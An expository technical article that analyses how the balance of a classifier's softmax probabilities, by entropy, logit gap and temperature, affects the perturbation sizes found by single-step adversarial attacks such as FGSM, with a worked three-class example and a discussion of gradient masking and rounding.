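# How the balance of a classifier's predicted probabilities affects the size of perturbations found by single-step attacks

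## What is measured: probability balance, single-step attacks and perturbation size

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In the usual example, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, someone shifts every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the label changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a method for finding such changes that takes very little computation, because the attacker works out only once which way to move the pixels.

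A classifier also assigns a probability to every possible class. The probabilities may be nearly equal, or one class may have almost all of the probability. This balance may affect how easily a single-step attack succeeds and how far the attacker has to move the input. The effect depends on how "balance" and "how far" are defined, and both have more than one definition in use.

### From an input to a loss

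A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes one score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

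Dividing every logit by a number $T$ greater than 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax makes the same output more balanced. With $T = 2$, the logits above become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the prediction stays the same. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this division as part of defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers against adversarial perturbations.

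The cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct class $y$. It is zero when all the probability is on $y$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that training already uses, computes all the entries together.

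By the chain rule the input gradient is a sum over classes,

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, write out this factor, prediction minus label, and it is through this factor that the balance of the probabilities enters the attack.

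### Attacks that take one step

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and wants the change $\eta$ that raises the loss most. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly $J(x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. Each pixel contributes its own product to that sum, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient:

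$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no other change within the limit increases the loss more. For a deep network, how well the step works depends on how close to linear the loss stays over a distance of $\epsilon$. They also explain why a tiny $\epsilon$ can be enough. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the sign step changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$.

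An attacker who faces a limit on the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation (its $L_2$ norm), and not on the largest change to any pixel (its $L_\infty$ norm), does better to keep the gradient's proportions:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x, y)\|_2}$$

Lyu and colleagues derive both formulas from a single problem. They maximise the linearised loss subject to $\|\eta\|_p \le \epsilon$ and obtain

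$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\left(\frac{|\nabla_x J|}{\|\nabla_x J\|_{p^*}}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^*} = 1.$$

Letting $p$ go to infinity gives FGSM, $p = 2$ gives the normalised gradient, and $p = 1$ puts the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest gradient. The two common formulas, for $p \to \infty$ and $p = 2$, appear unchanged in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025).

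A third single-step attack aims at a particular wrong answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, take the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, $y_{LL}$, and step so as to lower the loss for that class:

$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL}))$$

One reason to prefer this attack is that it avoids a problem in testing that Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. FGSM as written uses the true label, so a model trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This made one of their models more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason when discussing the multi-step version. On a dataset with many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from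 one breed of wolflike dog to another.

Multi-step attacks, of which projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard example, recompute the gradient after each of many small moves and keep the total change within $\epsilon$. They take more computation than single-step attacks and usually cause more misclassifications. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes single-step attacks as weak by modern standards but still highly effective against models not trained for robustness.

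### Three senses of "size"

Most experiments fix the perturbation size $\epsilon$ in advance as a budget and measure the attack's success rate or its complement, adversarial accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Kurakin and colleagues do this with $\epsilon$ on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. They report that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32. The error rate hardly changed across this sixteenfold range, so a success rate at one budget is a poor guide to how large a step a given image needs.

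Finding the smallest step that changes the label requires a search. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) compute a direction once, move the image along it in growing steps until the label changes, and then use binary search to find where it changes. Perturbation size here means the smallest step along that direction that changes the label. The procedure still counts as a single-step attack because it uses only one gradient, however many step lengths it tries.

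The remaining sense, which is easy to confuse with these, is the length of a raw gradient step, where the attacker adds the gradient itself, or a fixed multiple of it, without normalising it or taking signs. Rozsa and colleagues call the raw gradient direction the fast gradient value. If a change to the model makes every entry of the gradient a thousand times smaller, the raw step also becomes a thousand times shorter, while FGSM and the normalised $L_2$ step stay the same (as long as the computer can still represent the numbers). A short raw step therefore does not mean that a small perturbation is enough to change the label, and the step may well fail to change it. Rozsa and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the right multiple, so the gradient's original length doesn't matter.

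Perturbation sizes must also use the same scale and the same norm to be comparable. A budget of 16 on a 0-to-255 scale is about 0.063 on a 0-to-1 scale. On a 28-by-28 image, an FGSM step that changes all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of 2.8, so comparing $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ figures directly is of little use.

### The smallest perturbation and the one the attack finds

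Write $c(x)$ for the predicted class. The minimum perturbation size is the size of the smallest change of any kind that alters the prediction:

$$r_{\min}(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : c(x + \delta) \ne c(x)\}$$

It is a property of the classifier and the input, and no attack appears in the definition. The found perturbation size does depend on an attack. If $d$ is the direction that a single-step attack computes, scaled to length one in the same norm, then

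$$r_{\text{found}}(x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : c(x + \epsilon d) \ne c(x)\}.$$

The found size is never smaller than the minimum size, because every $\epsilon d$ is one of the changes $\delta$ over which the first minimum runs. The two are equal when $d$ points at a nearest place where the label changes, as it does for logistic regression; otherwise the found size is larger. Carlini and Wagner point out that a successful attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, that a lower bound requires a proof, and that FGSM was "not meant to produce the minimal adversarial perturbations". Wiyatno and colleagues note that searching for the best step length does not guarantee the minimum size, because the search stays on one line. They report that DeepFool, a multi-step attack built to find the nearest class boundary, produced perturbations five times smaller than FGSM's on two small image datasets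 and ten times smaller on ImageNet. DeepFool's sizes are also only upper bounds on the minimum size.

Sometimes no step along $d$ changes the label, so the found size has no finite value. An average over only the successes then leaves out the inputs on which the attack did worst. A larger step can also fail where a smaller one succeeded. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained model with the step towards the least likely class, its accuracy was 27.2% at $\epsilon = 8$ and 29.5% at $\epsilon = 16$, so on some images the step of 8 worked and the step of 16 did not. A fixed-budget test can therefore miss an image whose found size is well below the budget.

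### Two measures of balance

Prediction entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely, or 2.30 for ten classes. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) uses low entropy to mean a confident, peaked output.

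The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest, so it depends only on the top two classes. Since softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e^{z_i - z_j}$, the gap is also the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. It is zero when those probabilities are equal.

The measures always rank outputs the same way when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. An example with ten classes is a pair of outputs where one has 0.5 on each of two classes and almost nothing on the rest, and the other has 0.85 on one class and the remaining 0.15 split equally among the other nine.

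| Output | Prediction entropy | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, the rest near 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.85, the rest about 0.017 each | 0.75 | 3.93 |

The second output is slightly more balanced by entropy but far more peaked by logit gap. Its top class is 51 times as probable as any other, whereas a very small change is enough to decide the label in the first output. The claim that "balanced predictions are easier to attack" could therefore be true on one measure and false on the other for the same pair of inputs.

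How far an image must move to close a logit gap also depends on how fast the gap shrinks as the pixels change, so neither measure is a distance in input space. For example, doubling every logit doubles both the gap and the rate at which it shrinks, but the label still changes at exactly the same inputs.

Researchers can vary balance in three ways, which support different conclusions. The first is to compare inputs that get peaked outputs with inputs that get balanced ones within a single model, but these inputs also differ in much besides their probabilities. The second is to train models to produce different outputs. Pereyra and colleagues, for instance, compare a confidence penalty, which rewards high entropy during training, with label smoothing, which trains the model towards targets that leave a little probability on the wrong classes. Such training can move the class boundaries, so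 the minimum perturbation size may change along with the balance. The third is to rescale a trained model's logits with a temperature. This keeps every input's predicted class the same, so the minimum perturbation size cannot change, and any change in the found size must come from the attack.

### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking means that gradient attacks fail even though small adversarial perturbations exist. The found size is large or infinite, while the minimum size is small. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which classifiers trained on voting data often gave outputs of exactly 1 and 0. In these cases, numerical rounding had reduced the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image.

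Nobody can observe the minimum size directly in a large network, so researchers look for masking by its symptoms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supplies the list in common use:

- single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones
- attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with it
- attacks with no limit on size still fail on some inputs
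- random sampling near the input turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget brings no more successes

None of these should happen when the gradient is working. For example, a multi-step attack is strictly stronger than a single-step one, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also lists as a symptom a large difference between single-step attacks and other attacks, including multi-step ones, because the gradient at the input then gives no useful direction. Of the listed symptoms, this one bears most directly on the size of the perturbations found. If FGSM fails at some budget but PGD, a transfer attack (which uses perturbations computed on another model) or a gradient-free search succeeds at the same budget, then a perturbation within that budget existed and FGSM missed it. The difference has to be large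 because multi-step attacks usually do somewhat better even on a model with nothing wrong with its gradients, but there is no agreed threshold.

Showing none of the original five signs is also weak evidence that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It shows none of the five signs, yet fails against an attack that accounts for the randomness when estimating the gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that also show none of the signs. Their gradients are intact, but one term of the loss dominates the gradient and sends the attack in a poor direction, so the defences look more robust than they are.

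## A three-class classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier with three classes and two input values is enough to show how the balance of predicted probabilities affects the perturbation a single-step attack finds. Its class boundaries are straight lines, so we can calculate the minimum perturbation size exactly with simple arithmetic. If the attack needs a larger perturbation, the excess is due to the attack method.

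### The input gradient

Let each logit be a linear function of the input, $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, and let softmax act on the logits divided by a temperature $T$. The gradient of $z_i$ is then just the weight vector $w_i$, and the general formula (prediction minus label, times the gradient of each logit) becomes

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (p_i - t_i)\,w_i.$$

The correct class contributes $-(1-p_y)\,w_y$. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so this term splits into one piece $-p_j w_y$ for each wrong class $j$:

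$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(w_j - w_y).$$

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) proves the same identity for any differentiable network, with the logit gradients in place of the weight vectors.

Each difference $w_j - w_y$ is perpendicular to the boundary between class $j$ and the correct class, and points across it. The input gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the shortest routes to the different boundaries, and the weights are the probabilities of the wrong classes. Let $q_j = p_j/(1-p_y)$ be class $j$'s share of whatever probability the correct class leaves over. Then

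$$\nabla_x J = \frac{1-p_y}{T}\,\sum_{j \ne y} q_j\,(w_j - w_y).$$

The factor in front of the sum affects only the gradient's length. This factor shrinks as the output becomes peaked, so a raw gradient step gets shorter, but an FGSM step or a normalised $L_2$ step does not.

The sum sets the gradient's direction, which depends on how the leftover probability is divided among the wrong classes. If one wrong class holds nearly all of it, the gradient points toward that class's boundary. If several hold similar shares, the gradient points between their boundaries, which may be a poor direction for reaching any of them.

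### Two classes: the length changes and the direction doesn't

With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the gradient always points along $w_2 - w_1$ and balance has no influence on the direction. The normalised $L_2$ step takes the shortest route to the boundary. At temperature 1, for an input of class 1 with probability $p$, its found size is

$$r_{\text{found}} = r_{\min} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\|w_2 - w_1\|_2} = \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\|w_2 - w_1\|_2}.$$

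The denominator is the norm of the logit gap's gradient, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can shrink per unit of movement. It is set to 1 in the table. The last column gives the multiple of the raw gradient that just reaches the boundary.

| Probability of the correct class | Found $L_2$ size | Length of the gradient | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 22 |
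| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 460 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 92,100 |

In this classifier, inputs with peaked outputs are harder to attack. The input at 0.9999 lies about 23 times as far from the boundary as the input at 0.6. Its raw-gradient multiple is about 90,000 times as large, almost entirely because its gradient is smaller.

Multiplying both logits by ten raises the first input's probability from 0.6 to 0.983 and the second's from 0.9 to within $3 \times 10^{-10}$ of 1. Rescaling doesn't move the boundary, so the attack still finds perturbations of size 0.41 and 2.20. A probability of 0.983 therefore corresponds to a distance to the boundary of 0.41 in the rescaled classifier and 4.05 in the original.

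Experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues show how much gradient length can distort a comparison between attacks. They produced 1,000 adversarial examples against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with each of several losses. The attacks took many steps towards a chosen wrong class, so the results don't measure single-step attacks, but single-step attacks involve the same choice of step length. With one fixed multiplier for all methods, the raw cross-entropy gradient needed 114 steps on average to change the prediction and its sign needed 80. When Ozbulak and colleagues instead rescaled every step so that its absolute pixel changes had the same sum, the raw gradient needed 55 steps and the sign 116.

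The sign step had looked faster because taking signs makes the step larger. Comparing steps with the same sum of absolute changes isn't neutral either, because a sign step spreads that sum evenly and so has the smallest $L_2$ length of any step with that sum. However, the raw cross-entropy gradient also needed the least total $L_2$ perturbation of the methods compared, so the choice of norm doesn't explain the whole reversal.

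### Three classes: balance turns the step

Take an input of class 1 with logits $(2, 1, 0)$ and the weight vectors

$$w_1 = (-1, -1), \qquad w_2 = (0, -1.5), \qquad w_3 = (-0.8, 0).$$

The differences that enter the gradient are $w_2 - w_1 = (1, -0.5)$ and $w_3 - w_1 = (0.2, 1)$. Increasing the first input value raises the scores of both wrong classes relative to class 1. Increasing the second raises class 3's score relative to class 1 but lowers class 2's, so the attacker has to choose between classes 2 and 3.

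If the attacker moves along a direction $s$, class 1's lead over class $j$ shrinks by $(w_j - w_1)\cdot s$ per unit of step size. The step size that brings the two level is

$$\epsilon_j = \frac{z_1 - z_j}{(w_j - w_1)\cdot s},$$

and the found size is the smallest positive $\epsilon_j$. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, derive the $L_2$ version of this formula as an approximation for deep networks and small steps. For linear logits it is exact.

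To find the minimum $L_\infty$ size, we choose the signs of $s$ separately for each boundary and take the smaller distance. For class 2 the best step is $(+,-)$, which reduces the lead of 1 at a rate of 1.5, so the boundary is at 0.667. For class 3 it is $(+,+)$, which reduces the lead of 2 at a rate of 1.2, so the boundary is at 1.667. The minimum perturbation size is therefore 0.667 at any temperature.

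FGSM, on the other hand, has to get its signs from the gradient. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the gradient is

$$0.245\,(1, -0.5) + 0.090\,(0.2, 1) = (0.263, -0.032).$$

Its signs are $(+,-)$, so FGSM changes the label at 0.667, the minimum. At temperature 10 the probabilities are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. Leaving out the factor of $1/T$, which has no effect on signs, the gradient is

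$$0.332\,(1, -0.5) + 0.301\,(0.2, 1) = (0.392, 0.134).$$

The second sign has flipped, so FGSM now steps along $(+,+)$. In this direction it reaches class 3's boundary at 1.667, before class 2's at 2. No boundary has moved, but the perturbation it finds is 2.5 times as large as before.

The sign flips where $-0.5\,p_2 + p_3$ crosses zero, when class 3 is half as probable as class 2. Since $p_3/p_2 = e^{-1/T}$, this happens at $T = 1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$, where the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The perturbation size found by the attack jumps there because a sign can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 only at the flip itself.

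The normalised $L_2$ step changes direction gradually as the temperature rises. The smallest $L_2$ perturbation that changes the predicted class has size 0.894, and the step finds one of size 0.949 at temperature 1 and 1.276 at temperature 10. The step still crosses class 2's boundary at temperature 10, but less directly.

At temperature 10, FGSM still raises the loss, as it was designed to do. A step of size 1 along $(+,+)$ raises the loss from 1.002 to 1.056 and leaves the label at class 1. A step of the same size along $(+,-)$ raises it only to 1.032 but changes the label to class 2. When the wrong classes have similar probabilities, an attacker can raise the loss most by making both a little more likely, but this doesn't move either past class 1 with the smallest possible perturbation. Recomputing the gradient wouldn't help, because its signs remain $(+,+)$ throughout this region, so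 PGD at temperature 10 would also need a perturbation of size 1.667.

Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, prove that an FGSM step of any size never lowers the loss of a classifier with linear logits and softmax. This is because the loss is convex in the input, so it never falls below its linear approximation. They extend the result to networks with ReLU activations (units that pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero) for steps small enough that no unit switches on or off. The theorem covers only the loss, so a step can still be wasted, as the example at temperature 10 shows.

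Raising only the third logit, from 0 to 0.5, can also change the step's direction, even with the temperature kept at 1. The top probability falls only from 0.665 to 0.629, and the logit gap is still 1. But class 3 is now 0.61 times as probable as class 2, which is above the threshold of one half, so the signs become $(+,+)$. The found size rises from 0.667 to 1.25, while the minimum stays at 0.667.

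Raising only the first logit, from 2 to 5, makes the output much more peaked, with a top probability of 0.976, but doesn't change the ratio between the wrong classes' probabilities. FGSM keeps the signs $(+,-)$ and still finds the minimum perturbation, which is now 2.667 because the input lies further inside class 1. A more peaked output therefore doesn't improve the attack's direction by itself. Lowering the temperature does improve it here because it also concentrates the remaining probability on class 2.

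### What rounding does to a very peaked output

Exact arithmetic would give $(+,-)$ at every temperature below 1.44. Computers usually run classifiers in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits and gives a different result when the outputs are very peaked. The table lists the sizes an attacker would find in single precision. The minimum size is 0.667 in every row. The last column is for the single-step attack that aims at the least likely class, here class 3.

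| Temperature | Probabilities | Prediction entropy | Logit gap after division | FGSM signs | Found size, FGSM | Found size, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.095 | 0.1 | $(+,+)$ | 1.667 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.832 | 1 | $(+,-)$ | 0.667 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, $5\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0005 | 10 | $(+,-)$ | 0.667 | 1.667 |
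| 0.05 | 1, $2\times10^{-9}$, $4\times10^{-18}$ | $4\times10^{-8}$ | 20 | $(-,-)$ | none | 1.667 |
| 0.015 | 1, $1\times10^{-29}$, 0 | $8\times10^{-28}$ | 67 | $(0,-)$ | 2 | 1.667 |
| 0.009 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 111 | $(0,0)$ | none | 1.667 |

Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. When the total probability of the wrong classes is less than about half this spacing, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. If one wrong class has nearly all of that total, this happens at a logit gap of about 17 (16.6 or 17.3, depending on the order of the arithmetic operations).

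At temperature 0.05 the gap is 20. The program computes prediction minus label for class 1 as $1 - 1 = 0$, so the $w_1$ term drops out of the gradient. Before division by the temperature, what remains is

$$p_2 w_2 + p_3 w_3 \approx (-3\times10^{-18},\; -3\times10^{-9}),$$

while the true value is about $(2\times10^{-9}, -1\times10^{-9})$. FGSM takes signs, so the minute first entry counts as much as the second. Along $(-,-)$, class 1's lead over class 2 grows by 0.5 per unit of step size and its lead over class 3 grows by 1.2. The step points away from both boundaries, and no step length changes the label. It even lowers the loss, which Dou and colleagues' theorem rules out for the true gradient: a step of 0.5 takes the exact loss from $2\times10^{-9}$ to $1\times10^{-11}$.

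Whether the attack fails this way depends on a feature of the weights that doesn't affect the classifier's behaviour. Adding $(1, 1)$ to all three weight vectors shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same at every input. But $w_1$ is now zero, so losing its term doesn't change the gradient. FGSM gets the signs $(+,-)$ at temperature 0.05 and finds a perturbation of size 0.667. The found sizes for two classifiers with identical outputs can therefore be 0.667 and infinity.

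The remaining terms become zero at larger gaps. Single precision stores probabilities with full accuracy down to about $e^{-87}$ and rounds them to zero below about $e^{-104}$. At temperature 0.015, class 3's probability has underflowed to zero but class 2's has not, so the first entry of the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM then moves only the second input value, which happens to take it across class 2's boundary at 2. At temperature 0.009, both wrong probabilities are zero, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original input. In double precision, the same failures begin at a gap of about 37 and at logit differences between about 708 and 745.

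*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes the zero-gradient case in general terms and notes that adding a constant to all the logits leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, but rescaling them changes it. The same failure occurs in trained image classifiers.

Rounding also hides differences between fully peaked outputs. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, prove that once the top probability has rounded to 1, raising the largest logit further does not change that probability. They made three adversarial images that ResNet-50 classified with confidence 1, although their largest logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52.

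One remedy is to rescale the logits before computing the loss. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study an attack that multiplies all logits by $c = t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the current logit gap, treated as a constant when differentiating. They bound the relative error in the most important part of the gradient by

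$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{|c\,(1-p^c)\,\nabla_x(z_{2} - z_{1})|},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two largest logits, $p^c$ is the top probability after rescaling and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest rounding error, which they take as $2^{-23}$ in single precision. Treating the rounding error as a fixed amount is reasonable for the subtraction that fails here, because the numbers just below 1 are evenly spaced.

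An earlier version of the method used $t = 1$, chosen by experiment. Yu and colleagues instead choose the $t$ that minimises the bound. With two classes, this is the $t$ that maximises $t/(1+e^t)$, which is about 1.28. At $t = 1$ the expression is only about 3% below its maximum, so the older choice was nearly as good in that case.

In the worked example, dividing by the gap between the top two logits restores them to $(2, 1, 0)$ at every temperature, so FGSM finds a perturbation of size 0.667 in every row of the table. But the method only undoes the scaling. With logits of $(2, 1, 0.5)$, the gap is already 1, so rescaling with $t = 1$ changes nothing. FGSM still needs a perturbation of size 1.25 because the probabilities of the two wrong classes are too close to each other.

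Another remedy is to change the class in the loss. The least-likely-class attack lowers $-\log p_3$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x J(x, 3) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \ne 3} p_i\,(w_i - w_3).$$

Here the factor $1 - p_3$ sets the gradient's length, and it is close to 1 when the output is peaked on class 1. The gradient tends to $(w_1 - w_3)/T$, so rounding $p_1$ to 1 barely changes it. Stepping against the gradient moves the input straight towards class 3's boundary, as Ozbulak and colleagues' 2020 analysis also shows for targeted attacks in general. Their analysis adds that the gradient vanishes once the input is classified as the target with high confidence, but by then the attack has already succeeded.

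This attack also needs a larger perturbation when the probabilities are more balanced. At temperature 1, class 2 is still probable enough to affect the direction of the step, so the attack moves away from class 2 as well as class 1. The step has signs $(-,+)$ and needs a size of 2.5 to succeed. Below a temperature of $1/\ln 4 \approx 0.72$, the signs become $(+,+)$ and the required size falls to 1.667, the shortest distance to class 3. The attack never finds the overall minimum of 0.667, which is the distance to a different boundary, but unlike the other attack, it succeeds in every row.

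### The curvature that softmax adds

A single-step attack relies on the gradient at the starting point, so it matters how the gradient changes along the way. With linear logits, all the change comes from softmax. When a logit $z_j$ rises, the probability $p_i$ changes at the rate $p_i(1 - p_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-p_i p_j$ otherwise. In matrix form, these rates are

$$M = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

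The second derivative of the loss with respect to the input is then $W M W^\top / T^2$, where the columns of $W$ are the weight vectors. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) give this formula, without the temperature, for ReLU networks, which are linear in a small region around almost every input. A longer step can leave that region, and the network's nonlinearity then adds curvature.

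*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) interprets $v^\top M v$, for any vector $v$ with one entry per class, as the variance of $v_i$ when class $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$. The curvature of the loss along a perturbation $\eta$ is therefore $1/T^2$ times the variance, across classes, of the change $\eta$ makes to the logits. When one class has nearly all the probability, this variance is almost zero and the loss is almost flat.

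For two classes, *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the curvature to $p(1-p)$ times a fixed matrix built from the difference of the weight vectors. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$.

With three or more classes, the largest eigenvalue of $M$, which measures the strongest response to a change in the logits, peaks at 1/2 when two classes have probability 1/2 each. It is 1/3 when three classes are equally probable, so the most balanced output doesn't maximize it. In the worked example, it is lower at temperature 10 (0.351) than at temperature 1 (0.371), even though the entropy is higher. The eigenvalue is therefore better described as large when the top two classes have similar probabilities and the others have little.

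*Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) states that a change in the logits never moves the probability vector by more than half the length of that change. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proves a tighter limit that depends on the output. If the largest probability is $p$, the largest eigenvalue of the softmax Jacobian is at most $2p(1-p)$, which is about 0.02 at $p = 0.99$.

The loss is less curved around peaked outputs, but its gradient is also smaller there, so the lower curvature doesn't mean that peaked outputs suit a single-step attack better. In the two-class case with gradient norm 1, the curvature is $p(1-p)$ and the gradient is $1-p$, so their ratio is $p$. Relative to the gradient, the loss is about twice as curved at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$.

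This makes a straight-line forecast of the loss very inaccurate for peaked outputs. At $p = 0.99$ the loss is 0.010 and rises at a rate of 0.01, so the forecast is that it takes a step of 68 to reach 0.693, the loss at the boundary. The true distance is 4.60. At $p = 0.6$ the forecast is 0.46 and the true distance is 0.41. This error doesn't affect the attack, because the gradient keeps the same direction along the whole path and a search over step lengths finds the boundary. With three or more classes, the probabilities of the wrong classes can shift as the input moves, and the direction of the gradient can change with them.

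### An attack built on the same matrix

The matrix $W M W^\top / T^2$ also describes how sensitive the whole set of probabilities is to the input. In that role it is the Fisher information matrix of the input, which for any classifier is

$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i\,\big(\nabla_x \log p_i\big)\big(\nabla_x \log p_i\big)^\top.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately $\tfrac12\,\eta^\top F \eta$.

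Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) used this to build the one-step spectral attack (OSSA) in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. OSSA looks for the perturbation of a given $L_2$ length that changes the probabilities most, rather than the one that most raises the loss. That perturbation lies along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. Because the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, the attack tests one direction and reverses it if the loss doesn't rise.

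OSSA moves the input only once, but it requires more computation than FGSM before that step. It needs the gradient of the loss for many classes, and it finds the eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random starting vector by $F$, without storing the full matrix. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues sampled classes according to their predicted probabilities, drawing about a fifth as many samples as there are classes. This cut the computation time from about 48 seconds to about 3.

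The experiments compared OSSA with the ordinary one-step gradient attack on three networks, using binary search to find the smallest $L_2$ step that changed the label. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Mean found size, gradient step | Mean found size, OSSA | Success rate, gradient step | Success rate, OSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
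| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The mean size of the perturbations found fell by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The attacks had different success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the means for those datasets may cover slightly different sets of images. Still, the result fits the analysis above: for some images, a smaller perturbation existed at the same starting point, but the gradient of the loss did not point towards it.

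The worked example shows the same thing. At temperature 1, the leading eigenvector is proportional to $(1, -0.86)$ and changes the label at an $L_2$ size of 0.922, compared with 0.949 for the normalised gradient and a minimum of 0.894. At temperature 10, it is proportional to $(1, -1.69)$ and needs a size of 1.065, while the gradient needs 1.276. Its second entry is negative at both temperatures, which is the sign needed for class 2's boundary. More balanced probabilities still increase the perturbation size this attack needs, but by less than they do for the gradient.

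Zhao and colleagues also plotted the size of the perturbation found against the largest eigenvalue of $F$ for 800 randomly chosen images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The size fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the eigenvalue, and they concluded that the eigenvalue measures local vulnerability.

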